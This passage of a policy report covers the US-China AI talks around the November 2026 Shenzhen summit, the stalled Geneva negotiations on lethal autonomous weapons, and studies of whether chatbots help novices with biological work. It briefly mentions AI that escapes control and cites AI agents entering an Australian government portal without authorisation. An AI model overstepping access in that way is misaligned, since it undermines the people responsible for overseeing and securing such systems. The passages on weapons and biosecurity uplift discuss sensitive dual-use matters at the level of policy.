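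Chinese officials have used the phrase consistently. Wang repeated it to two American visitors on 23 October, adding that the two countries should discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). Beijing and Washington disagree more plainly about global rules. Beijing presents the bilateral talks as a step towards them, with the United Nations at the centre, while Trump has rejected "globalist" regulation.

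### What the officials might discuss

The shared text lists no dangers, so the best guide to the American agenda is Bessent's September list of uncontrollable agents and non-state actors with cyber or biological weapons. According to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, Bessent suggested that future sessions could discuss protocols for responding to these threats. China did not adopt the list. Guo Jiakun, China's foreign ministry spokesman, said only that Beijing was ready to continue the exchanges, which he called an "important pathway".

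There is also an unofficial Chinese list. In October, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account connected with China's state broadcaster, proposed three subjects in a commentary titled *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What will the November China–US AI dialogue discuss?"). A person close to the Chinese negotiators told the account that time had been very short in September, so the two sides planned to take up specific problems in November.

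The first proposal was a common scale of risk, so that both governments would mean the same thing by a "major" danger or a serious loss of control. The second was a set of rules for reporting incidents, with deadlines and consequences for a government that failed to report. The last was to place the talks in a wider framework in which China took a full part and more countries had a voice. The account also quoted Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, who thought that Washington might move slowly and that California could try out cooperation first.

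AI that escapes control is the only one of the three subjects proposed for the talks that both Bessent and the Chinese commentary list. Only Bessent lists biological weapons, although Wang's remark about misuse might cover them. Neither list includes autonomous weapons.

Bessent gave a more technical description in a speech on 10 November, reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models, set up a direct line for alerting each other to serious incidents, and exchange practices for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". He also said the two countries should have no illusions about their differences over AI.

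### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen, their third meeting of the year. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* described hand-holding and a brief hug. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers can rent in foreign data centres.

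The Chinese government's written account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Xinhua presents this as Xi's remark, not as an agreement. It does report an agreement to "map out an action plan" for the relationship as a whole. The account does not mention AI in military decisions.

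On the same day, the two leaders and President Vladimir Putin of Russia issued a joint written declaration that repeated that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised dialogue on nuclear risks, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026).

The military understanding on AI became public a day later, on 20 November, when Bessent spoke to the television channel CNBC. VOA confirmed that it was not in any written statement released after the talks. Bessent described it in three ways during the interview, which The Straits Times quoted, and the differences matter:

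- Humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes".
- SI should not be allowed to be autonomous for "major military actions".
- "No major military operation should be launched" without the involvement of a human being.

Suppose a commander approves an offensive in which 500 drones spend three days choosing and attacking targets by themselves. This would keep the last version of the promise, because a person launched the operation. The first version would forbid the offensive if each drone's attack counts as a military decision. Whether the middle version allows it depends on whether "the action" means the whole offensive or each strike.

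Neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out. At least four terms need a definition:

- "Major". The number of troops or weapons is a poor guide, since sinking a single warship takes one missile and could start a war.
- "Involved". A person might pick every target, approve a long list that software has drawn up, or watch a screen with a stop button. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech article, asks whether approval of the whole operation would be enough or whether a commander would have to confirm each strike.
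- "Launched". Read strictly, this covers the start of an operation and nothing afterwards.
- "Autonomous". A literal reading would cover the Phalanx, which navies would be unlikely to give up.

Governments have argued over similar wording for years in Geneva, where a conference of the CCW's parties ended the same week. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the understanding needs clear limits on which decisions must be left to humans.

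If Bessent's account is accurate, Shenzhen went further than Lima by extending human involvement from nuclear weapons to other military operations. But the evidence for this is weaker. Both Lima readouts contain the same sentence, while for Shenzhen there is only Bessent's recollection, in three versions, and a Chinese text that does not mention the subject. The public evidence does not show whether China left the point out because its officials regarded "human control" as covering it or because Xi had agreed to something vaguer than Bessent described.

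Trump made another promise on 20 November. After remarking that super intelligence "may be too super", he told reporters at the White House, "President Xi and I agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails." KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that nobody had said what the guardrails would contain or when officials would negotiate them. Still, Trump's tone had changed in eight weeks. The broadcaster linked the announcement to a series of technology outages in the United States, after which Trump replaced the White House's cyber director.

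### The session due in November

The date of the officials' meeting was less clear than that of the presidents'. On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. Mao Ning, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman, told the reporter to ask the responsible department, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行*. On 21 November United Daily News reported that the two governments had set the meeting for 27 November. Their teams were still settling the agenda and participants through the trade channel, partly online.

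It is unconfirmed whether that session took place. Bessent had said it would cover methods for testing models before release and the incident line. The presidents' next opportunity is the G20 summit of large economies in Miami in December, where they expect to meet for the fourth time in 2026.

### Is this as far as the relationship can go?

In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Brookings researcher Kyle Chan, speaking before Shenzhen, called "some kind of arms control treaty for AI" very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Chan also suggested that Trump agreed to talk because confidence in the American lead gives him room to approve discussions. If that is right, a Chinese advance could make Washington more reluctant to talk just as the dangers grow.

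Cui Fan, an economist and professor at the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, told Global Times that Washington seems to want the two countries to manage risks jointly while it keeps its technological advantage. Beijing has little reason to accept binding limits on those terms. Three years of summits have produced no agreed restriction on AI beyond one sentence about nuclear weapons, which supports the sceptics' main point.

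An emergency channel requires less trust than a treaty. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in the same Straits Times article, imagines AI agents getting into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, much as OpenAI's agents got into an Australian government portal. LaRoche writes that it is unclear how either government would assure the other that it was not making a deliberate attack. Without a channel, officials in Beijing who found an American company's agents inside a power company's network would have to guess at the motive, possibly while deciding how to retaliate. Washington could use a channel to tell them within the hour that a test had gone wrong and offer technical details to support this.

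The assurance would be only as credible as the evidence behind it, because a government that had ordered an attack would say the same thing. Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund, asks whether a stolen model, an intrusion or a market crash would count as an incident, and who will staff each end of the line.

A crisis line also helps only if the other side answers. Beijing suspended several military channels in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers, and China declined. The two governments restored the military channels at the Woodside summit nine months later. Officials are more likely to pick up in a crisis if they already know their counterparts and use the line for routine business, which is an argument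 for holding the dialogue's sessions on schedule even when there is nothing to sign. Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, told CBS News that the emphasis on working-level contacts looked like an effort to make stability between the two countries outlast their leaders' personal diplomacy.

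## Why have governments failed to agree binding limits on autonomous weapons?

Most governments at a Geneva conference on autonomous weapons, which ended two days after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, wanted to start negotiating a treaty. Instead, the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed that experts would work on an "instrument" for two more years before recommending whether it should be legally binding.

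The CCW decides by consensus, so a single government can block an agreement, and the governments already building autonomous weapons have the most to give up. This explains much of the failure, but governments also disagree about which weapons to limit. Depending on how a few disputed terms are defined, a treaty could cover every automatic gun on a warship or no weapon that an army would want.

### The case for limits

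Like operators of the Harpy, a radar-hunting drone, users of autonomous weapons in general probably do not know who or what they will hit, or when and where, according to *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). The ICRC is a humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, also known as international humanitarian law (IHL). These laws require attackers to distinguish combatants from civilians, avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain, and take precautions. It is hard to weigh the possible harm to civilians without knowing where an attack will happen.

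The same autonomous weapon can endanger civilians far more in one place than in another. Suppose, for illustration, that a drone's software is right 99 per cent of the time when it sorts vehicles into tanks and other traffic. Around a town with 10 tanks and 1,000 civilian vehicles, it would recognise about 10 tanks and mistake about 10 cars and lorries for tanks, so about half the vehicles it might attack would be civilian. On an evacuated stretch of front with 10 tanks and 10 civilian vehicles, it would average one such mistake in every ten searches. Only someone who knows the area can tell whether using the drone there is reckless.

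Accountability is a separate worry. A court can try a soldier who deliberately shoots a civilian, but if a drone targets a civilian by mistake, the commander may have had no reason to expect it, and the programmer may have written the software years earlier. Panama's delegate told the Geneva experts that they needed to keep the concept of human control partly so that courts could establish who was responsible for a war crime, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

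Autonomous weapons could also escalate a crisis faster than commanders can respond. If two navies' armed drones patrol the same strait and one fires because of a fault, the other side's drones might return fire within seconds, before either admiral has heard about the fault. Human crews would respond more slowly, and that delay can be useful in a crisis. Bruun and colleagues report that governments mentioned miscalculation and unintended escalation when the UN Secretary-General asked them about military AI more generally.

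The UN human rights office warned before the November conference that autonomous weapons aimed at people could reach armed groups and criminal organisations unless governments prohibited them, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). Campaigners add that the weapons are fairly cheap to make. The risk of their spread gives large military powers a selfish reason to want some limits, since a weapon that needs no trained pilot is more useful to a militia than to an air force with plenty of pilots.

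### The military case against them

Singapore's delegate told the experts that a rule requiring people to keep control throughout an operation would make automatic air defence impossible, because people react too slowly to incoming missiles. Few governments dispute this, so most proposals would regulate such systems rather than ban them.

Radio jamming gives armies another reason to want autonomous weapons. The pilot of a remote drone needs a video link, and an enemy can bring the drone down by jamming it. Software that can finish the attack without the pilot solves this problem. Russia and Ukraine also fly drones that trail a thin optical fibre for many kilometres, which jammers cannot block and which leaves the pilot in control until impact. But the fibre limits a drone's range and can snag, so armies still want autonomy as well.

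Russia also argues that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm war does to civilians. Its delegate told a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that their advantages were already visible, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The argument is more convincing for software that guides a weapon to its target than for software that selects the target. Software that keeps a drone on course towards a truck chosen by a pilot makes a miss less likely, which makes bystanders safer. But this is not evidence that software could distinguish a truck carrying ammunition from one carrying food.

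Governments also fear falling behind, as in the prisoner's dilemma described earlier. A rival's cheating would be especially hard to spot here because a software update could make a remotely piloted drone autonomous without changing its appearance.

Governments that oppose a treaty also have a legal argument. IHL already applies to every weapon, so a weapon that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians is already illegal. On this view, a new treaty would either repeat existing law or restrict weapons that armies can use lawfully. But governments in Geneva have disagreed about what existing law requires of the people who launch autonomous weapons, which weakens the argument.

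### What armies already use

Khaama Press, drawing on Reuters, names Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East as conflicts where weapons with autonomous capabilities have caused concern. That term is broad enough to include an Iranian-designed Shahed drone that navigates by itself to coordinates entered before launch, even though a person chose the target.

In Ukraine, both sides use drones that can steer themselves through the last stretch of an attack. The pilot finds and marks a vehicle, and the software keeps the drone on course if jamming cuts the video near the ground. Most of these drones fall outside the description of LAWS because the pilot still selects the target. Some manufacturers also offer software that finds targets itself, but an observer who watches a drone hit a truck usually cannot tell which kind of software it used.

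Israeli journalists reported in 2024 that the Israeli army had used a program called Lavender to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. Officers approved the names before aircraft attacked, so Lavender was not an autonomous weapon, even if the approval was hasty. The Harpy, described earlier, is an autonomous weapon, and Israel has had it for decades.

The public evidence is thinnest for Sudan, where both sides fly armed drones but reports rarely establish who or what picked the targets. The closest thing to an official finding of autonomous attack comes from Libya. A UN panel reported in 2021 that forces there had used Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones programmed to attack without a data link. The panel did not establish that the drones had killed anyone. *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, in the Los Angeles Times, cites activists who say that armed forces have used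 drones that strike independently in some places, but not yet widely.

### The disputed words

The GGE met for a total of 30 days from 2024 to 2026. Its chair, Robert in den Bosch, revised a draft called the "rolling text" after each round of talks. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, describes a LAWS as a combination of weapons and other technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks.

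China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on keeping the word "lethal" because it is in the group's official title. Most other governments wanted to remove it. According to Bruun and colleagues, these governments argued that death is an effect of using a weapon, not a property of the weapon, and that a government could exempt a drone by saying that it only injures people or destroys radars. The 2025 draft adopted the ICRC's suggestion to keep the word but add a clause making clear that a weapon is not excluded from the draft's description just because it can be used without killing.

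India, Japan and Singapore wanted a weapon to count as autonomous only if it identifies, selects and engages targets. They feared that a description without "identify" would cover ordinary guided missiles. New Zealand, Panama, Switzerland and Britain replied that selecting a target already includes identifying it. The word might also let the owner of a crude drone that dives on any source of heat claim that the rules do not apply, because the drone does not identify anything in the usual sense. Such a drone is more dangerous to civilians than one that recognises tanks. "Identify" remained in the 2025 draft.

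On 4 September 2026, the experts settled on a description of lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) that uses the phrase "is capable of". According to a United Nations transcript of the session, In den Bosch explained that the description depends on what a system can do, regardless of its designers' intentions or its main function. The group had considered proposals based on purpose but did not adopt them. Under this description, even a naval defence gun like the Phalanx is a LAWS, although the 2025 draft left room to exclude certain types of system later.

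In den Bosch also distinguished between a group of targets that people have picked, such as a particular enemy formation, and a category such as "tanks". If a commander names the formation, people have chosen the targets, but a weapon that finds its own targets within a named category is a LAWS. An army could still blur the distinction by calling every tank in a valley a formation.

Most governments accepted the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment" during 2025 because it let them agree without settling how much control is enough. That depends on the situation. For example, a gun defending a ship at sea needs less supervision than a drone over a city. But they disagreed about the phrase's legal status. Austria, Pakistan and the International Committee of the Red Cross held that international humanitarian law already implies a duty of human control and judgment. The United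 States regarded the phrase as useful guidance on obeying the law, not as a legal requirement in itself.

By the final week of talks, the chair was proposing "control and human judgment", which moved "human" from the front of the phrase to the middle. Israel's delegate welcomed the change, saying the old order encouraged people to read the phrase as a demand for continuous human control over a weapon in operation. Britain's delegate added that human action is only one part of the control an army exercises. Portugal objected that control must be inherently human. Greece preferred the old wording but could accept the new one because the text made clear that people exercise control. Bangladesh worried that a reference to "indirect" control could reduce human involvement to a formality.

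The ICRC's delegate offered what seems the most workable answer, that international humanitarian law requires people to control a weapon's effects in a particular attack, but not necessarily to control the machine directly. They can control those effects by limiting where the weapon flies, for how long and what it searches for.

Most governments now accept a two-tier structure that would ban lethal autonomous weapons that cannot be used in compliance with international humanitarian law and regulate the rest. It has wide support partly because the bans demand so little. In the 2025 draft, they apply to weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, that cause unnecessary suffering, or whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. Any government that obeys existing law should already have given up such weapons.

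The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed two additions that would change what armies may do. The first was a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC doubted that such weapons could be used in any realistic combat situation without a serious risk of unlawful attacks, for instance on wounded or surrendering soldiers. The second would restrict other autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A civilian bus, by contrast, is a lawful target only while it carries soldiers, and a drone that finds it later may hit schoolchildren.

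Earlier drafts included the restriction to objects that are military by nature, but the July 2026 version did not. Negotiators removed more in the final bargaining. Austria complained that a few delegations had brought "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute, and that the experts had deleted important paragraphs. France noted that the agreed elements, unlike the 2025 draft, did not limit a system's ability to modify its own mission parameters. Türkiye accepted the result on the understanding that it created no new obligations and should not become a step towards a binding treaty.

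### A drone that loses its radio link

Suppose an artillery brigade launches a loitering drone, one that circles until it finds something to attack, over a strip of enemy territory. A pilot watches its video. Twenty minutes into the flight, jamming cuts the link. What happens next depends on the software that the brigade loaded beforehand:

- The drone flies home or crashes in an empty field. It is not a LAWS, since it cannot attack without its pilot.
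- The pilot had already marked one armoured vehicle, and the drone follows that vehicle and strikes it. A person chose the target, so this drone probably falls outside the description too.
- The drone keeps searching and attacks the first vehicle that matches the images stored in its memory. It identifies, selects and engages a target by itself, so it is a LAWS.

The agreed description of a lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS) depends on what the weapon can do, so a drone that can search for targets on its own after losing radio contact is a LAWS from the moment a brigade buys it, even if the radio never fails.

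That does not make it illegal. Under the 2025 draft, the brigade should limit the types of target, the duration of the flight, the area and the number of attacks. It should keep the drone within a defined perimeter and ensure that it cannot significantly rewrite its own mission. It must also be able to deactivate the drone in time "and/or" equip it with a means of destroying or disabling itself. A pilot with no radio link cannot deactivate the drone, but because of the "and/or", a timer that destroys it after ten minutes without contact would meet this last requirement.

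The brigade could therefore send the drone to hunt tanks for ten minutes over land that civilians have left. Hunting lorries on the same flight would be much harder to justify, because lorries have civilian uses and the pilot can no longer look at them. The ICRC's proposed restriction would forbid the hunt for lorries altogether, and its proposed ban would forbid a hunt for soldiers. Without those provisions, a lawyer has to judge each flight separately, usually before anyone can know all the facts.

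### What Washington, Beijing and Moscow would accept

The American rules are in Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and rewrote in January 2023. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the directive does not require a person to approve each attack. A weapon that selects its own targets normally needs approval from senior officials before development begins and again before troops receive it. Automatic defences such as the Phalanx are exempt if an operator supervises them, and the deputy secretary can waive the review in an urgent case.

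The 2012 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons required that a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned craft be unable, after losing communications, to attack targets that an authorised operator had not already selected. A drone that lost its link could still finish an attack on a selected target. One that searched for new targets would not qualify as semi-autonomous, but the Pentagon could still approve it as an autonomous weapon. The directive binds only the Pentagon, and a later secretary can rewrite it without asking Congress or any ally, so other governments cannot rely on it as they could on a treaty.

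China has put forward a very narrow definition. In a working paper of April 2018, its delegation listed five characteristics of a lethal autonomous weapons system: it carries enough force to kill; no person intervenes in or controls it at any point in the task; nobody can stop it once it has started; it kills regardless of conditions and targets; and it learns from its surroundings in ways that exceed human expectations. In a second paper, in 2022, China called weapons with these features "unacceptable" and said highly autonomous weapons were "acceptable" if people could suspend them at any time.

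If a weapon must have all five characteristics to count, the ban would take nothing useful from China's military, because no general wants a weapon that cannot be stopped and attacks everything. The ban would not cover our searching drone. Even without a timer, the drone has fixed target images, so it does not evolve, and it attacks one kind of vehicle, so it does not kill regardless of target. China also proposed to ban only the use of such weapons, which would leave governments free to develop, build and stockpile them. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) listed China among 40 countries that had called for new law but added the words "on use only".

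Chinese diplomats say little about when they would sign a treaty. In September 2026 their delegate welcomed the experts' report and asked for a "mutually acceptable" mandate for the next stage. According to Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*, China favours a binding instrument "when conditions have matured", a position that Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French institute Ifri calls a calculated ambiguity. It lets China side with the majority while the United States takes the blame for blocking a treaty.

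Russia openly opposes a treaty. Its delegate told the September meeting that there were no convincing arguments for additional restrictions or prohibitions, that IHL applied in full, and that each state should decide how to exercise human control. Russia wanted to continue the talks, but only within the CCW, where it has a veto.

The United States moved closer to Russia's position on treaties but remained more constructive about the details. The US delegate praised the agreed description and asked for a multi-year mandate, more meetings, technical subgroups and voluntary exchanges on national practice. In early October, according to Excélsior, the United States proposed a five-year process leading to a non-binding instrument. Campaigners and the ICRC wanted governments to finish a treaty in one year.

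### The votes in New York

Governments that cannot outvote the great powers in Geneva can outvote them at the UN General Assembly, but its resolutions on this subject are not binding. The First Committee, which includes all member states, votes on disarmament resolutions in the autumn before the full Assembly does.

| Vote | For | Against | Abstaining | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
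| General Assembly, December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | Yes | Abstained | No |
| General Assembly, December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | Yes | Abstained | No |
| General Assembly, December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | No | Abstained | No |
| First Committee, October 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | No | Abstained | No |

The United States switched to voting no after Trump returned to office. Bruun and colleagues attribute the change to the new administration, rising geopolitical tension and objections to the wording, among other factors. Israel, which had abstained in 2024, also switched to no. In 2026, Belarus, Israel, North Korea and Russia joined the United States in voting no (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons*, 2026).

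Small differences in the vote totals mean little because attendance varies. The 2025 resolution got 156 votes in committee, according to the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2025), and 164 in the Assembly a few weeks later. More significantly, support held up while the resolutions asked for more. The 2023 resolution requested a report from the Secretary-General, and the 2024 resolution requested two days of consultations. The 2025 resolution urged the experts to finish their draft with a view to future negotiations, and the 2026 resolution called on governments to negotiate.

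More governments became prepared to negotiate in Geneva. Brazil spoke for 42 of them in September 2025. Less than a year later, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70, of which 66 were parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Those 66 were a majority of the parties, but the CCW works by consensus, so a majority was not enough to open negotiations.

### Promises short of a treaty

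Governments have also tried voluntary promises, such as the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in February 2023. Its supporters commit to measures such as legal reviews, testing, senior oversight of important systems, and being able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. More than 50 governments have endorsed it, including Britain, France, Germany and Japan, but not China or Russia. The declaration contains no bans and no means of checking compliance, so it is mainly useful for spreading procedures among armies that already cooperate with the American one.

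The Netherlands and South Korea started a parallel series of summits called Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). These meetings cover all military AI, including software that advises commanders, and produce voluntary statements. About 60 governments endorsed the first statement, in The Hague in 2023, including the United States and China. About as many endorsed the second, in Seoul in 2024, but China did not.

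The third summit took place in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, several months late. Only 35 of the 85 governments present signed its declaration. Britain, Canada, France, Germany, the Netherlands, South Korea and Ukraine were among them, but the United States and China were not. Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, said governments were in a prisoner's dilemma because they wanted responsible limits but were unwilling to accept restrictions that their adversaries did not.

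In 2023, governments that refuse binding limits signed voluntary texts. Since then the two most important signatories have dropped out, even though signing imposes almost no obligations. The objection to a treaty therefore cannot only be that it would be legally binding. The understanding that Bessent described after Shenzhen, which would keep people involved in major military operations, is a partial exception, but no text of it exists.

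### What the Review Conference decided

The CCW's parties hold a review conference every five years. The sixth, in December 2021, ended with a vague mandate to consider proposals over ten days of meetings in 2022. Human Rights Watch blamed Russia, the United States, India and Israel for blocking negotiations. The United States had suggested a voluntary code of conduct, which won little support.

Expectations were higher for the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, from 16 to 21 November 2026. The experts had a consensus text, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres had asked governments to conclude a binding instrument by the end of the year. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting formal negotiations. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), three campaign groups asked for a one-year mandate to write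 a new protocol, the form that binding rules take under the CCW.

The parties spent much of the week on procedure. Russian objections forced the chair to cancel several formal meetings, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). Excélsior had reported beforehand that Russia was fighting over procedure to prevent the European Union from denouncing the war in Ukraine at the conference. The parties never formally reviewed the convention, which was the official purpose of the meeting.

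The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments, which close to 100 governments wanted. Some delegations rejected the word "negotiate", so the parties replaced it with "develop", as the conference's president, Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, explained in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Other accounts use "elaborate" instead of "develop". The experts will work on an instrument through 2027 and 2028 and then recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol.

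The new mandate is a real but modest change from the previous one. In 2023 the parties told the experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). The experts are now to develop the instrument itself, but its nature is still open. The time allowed is closer to the one year campaigners wanted than to the five Washington wanted. The recommendation will again need consensus in 2028, so Washington can still take back anything it conceded on legal force.

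Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding instrument was still open. The ICRC regretted what it saw as a missed opportunity, and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, complained that governments had agreed only to talk for a fourteenth year. Nakamitsu is right about the procedure, but nobody has explained why the United States or Russia would find a binding protocol more acceptable in 2028, when both will probably have more autonomous weapons in service.

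### A treaty without the great powers

Governments that want a treaty could negotiate one outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). When CCW talks on landmines stalled, Canada and other governments negotiated a separate ban, which opened for signature in 1997. Norway led a similar effort that produced a 2008 treaty on cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs. The UN General Assembly can also open negotiations by majority vote. A conference it convened adopted a treaty banning nuclear weapons in 2017, but no nuclear-armed state has joined.

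The landmine treaty is the most encouraging precedent. The United States, Russia and China never joined, but more than 160 countries did, trade in the mines almost ended, and the United States hardly used them for decades after 1991. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people might similarly influence manufacturers, investors and armies that care about their reputation.

The landmine treaty has become a less encouraging precedent since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, because Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have all left it to strengthen their defences against Russia. Mines were also an old technology that most armies could do without, whereas autonomous drones are new, useful and improving. The armies most interested in these drones include several that a treaty on autonomous weapons would most need to cover.

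Several states also strongly prefer to keep the talks in Geneva. South Korea's delegate argued in September that separate forums would undermine a coherent set of rules and that major states had to be part of the process. South Africa, which wanted a negotiating mandate, also warned against moving the talks. Russia called discussion elsewhere counterproductive, for its own reasons.

A treaty negotiated outside the CCW would do little to stop the United States, China and Russia from using autonomous weapons against one another, and the CCW at least keeps all three in the talks. But an outside treaty among a hundred or more governments could help stop such weapons spreading to police forces, militias and smaller armies, even without those three, if it included enough of the countries that make the drones and their parts. Supporters do not have to choose between the CCW and an outside treaty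 yet. They can use the two years to draft the protocol they want, including the ICRC's bans, and take it to the UN General Assembly in New York if the experts' recommendation in 2028 falls short.

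## How far does AI raise the biological weapons threat, and what joint action is proposed?

Governments still disagree about whether to ban any autonomous weapon, but they banned biological weapons half a century ago. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972 forbids its parties to develop, produce or stockpile disease agents and toxins for hostile use, "whatever their origin or method of production", so it also covers weapons made from AI-designed viruses. Governments are less sure how much AI helps people who would ignore the ban, and the treaty provides no inspectors to catch them.

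### Advice from chatbots, designs from specialised tools

A chatbot can explain a scientific paper or suggest why an experiment failed, which is most useful to somebody without much training. A biological design tool proposes new sequences, the strings of letters that represent DNA or proteins. Its user needs enough training to judge the proposals and a laboratory to test them.

A person might ask an AI agent in plain English to run biological design software they do not understand. Steph Guerra, who leads work on AI and biology at the American research institute RAND, discusses agents alongside chatbots and sequence tools in RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026). *DRYLAB-Bench* (2026), a set of tests run entirely on computers, found that agents scored higher on a measure of biosecurity risk once they had design tools. It is less certain why. The agents cited the tools' results in about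 three quarters of their revisions, but the researchers had not yet run the obvious control of checking whether scores fall when the results are scrambled. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (2026), by Lee, Worland and colleagues at RAND, called for targeted tests of agents' design abilities.

### What novices managed in a real laboratory

The largest public trial of chatbots in a laboratory took place in the summer of 2025. Active Site, an American research group, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work through the main stages of making a virus, using a harmless one as a stand-in. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use chatbots from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the web, and 76 to use the web alone (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*).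 The chatbots ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Nobody taught the participants any laboratory technique, and the assessors did not know who had used a chatbot.

Four of the 77 chatbot users (5.2 per cent) completed the three core stages, compared with five of the 76 people in the web group (6.6 per cent). With so few finishers, the results are compatible with a chatbot success rate anywhere from a quarter of the web group's rate to 2.6 times that group's rate, so the trial cannot show whether the chatbot was useless or fairly useful.

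Chatbot users did better on the parts that more people managed. When growing cells, 69 per cent of them succeeded, against 55 per cent of the web group, and they did so about six days sooner. They were ahead at 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues then pooled all the tasks and estimated that chatbots made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The range around this estimate, 0.74 to 2.62, includes the possibility that chatbots made success less likely, and the researchers added this analysis after planning the trial. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot.

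Some commentators concluded that the barrier was tacit knowledge, the practical skill people pick up only by doing laboratory work. Others thought the models of mid-2025 were not good enough. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), with colleagues from RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested these explanations by reading the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the chatbots.

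Rodriguez and colleagues concentrated on a task that began with choosing the right ready-made pieces of DNA, which participants could do at a desk. In the original analysis, 56 chatbot users had chosen correctly and only 12 of them finished the task, so poor hands-on skill seemed to explain the 44 failures. But many of the 56 had ordered several pieces and then used the wrong ones. The reanalysis found that only 29 had used the right pieces and the right method. On that count, 27 of the 44 failures began with a wrong choice, often after wrong advice from a chatbot, and the success rate among people who started correctly was 41 per cent instead of 21.

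The 41 per cent may overstate what novices can do, because the people who chose correctly may also have been the more careful workers. Still, better models can remove the barrier of wrong advice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. They expect future trials to find more uplift, but nobody has yet repeated the experiment to test this.

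*The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026), by SecureBio scientists, goes further and argues that biosecurity specialists rely too much on attackers' inexperience. The trial partly supports this. Five people completed the core stages without AI, although they had a fully equipped laboratory and half of all participants studied biological subjects. About 94 per cent of participants did not finish, which suggests that inexperience still stops most people for at least eight weeks.

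### Why novices and experts get different results

AI looks much more helpful in computer-based tests. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang et al., 2026) found that access to chatbots raised novices' accuracy on biology questions from about 5 per cent to more than 17 per cent, and that novices with chatbots beat experts on some tests. According to METR (2026), an organisation that measures AI abilities, OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94 per cent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Leading models also match or beat experts on *ABC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on tasks that combine biology and programming. The study also checked one result in a laboratory, where a robot joined pieces of DNA using instructions written by a model.

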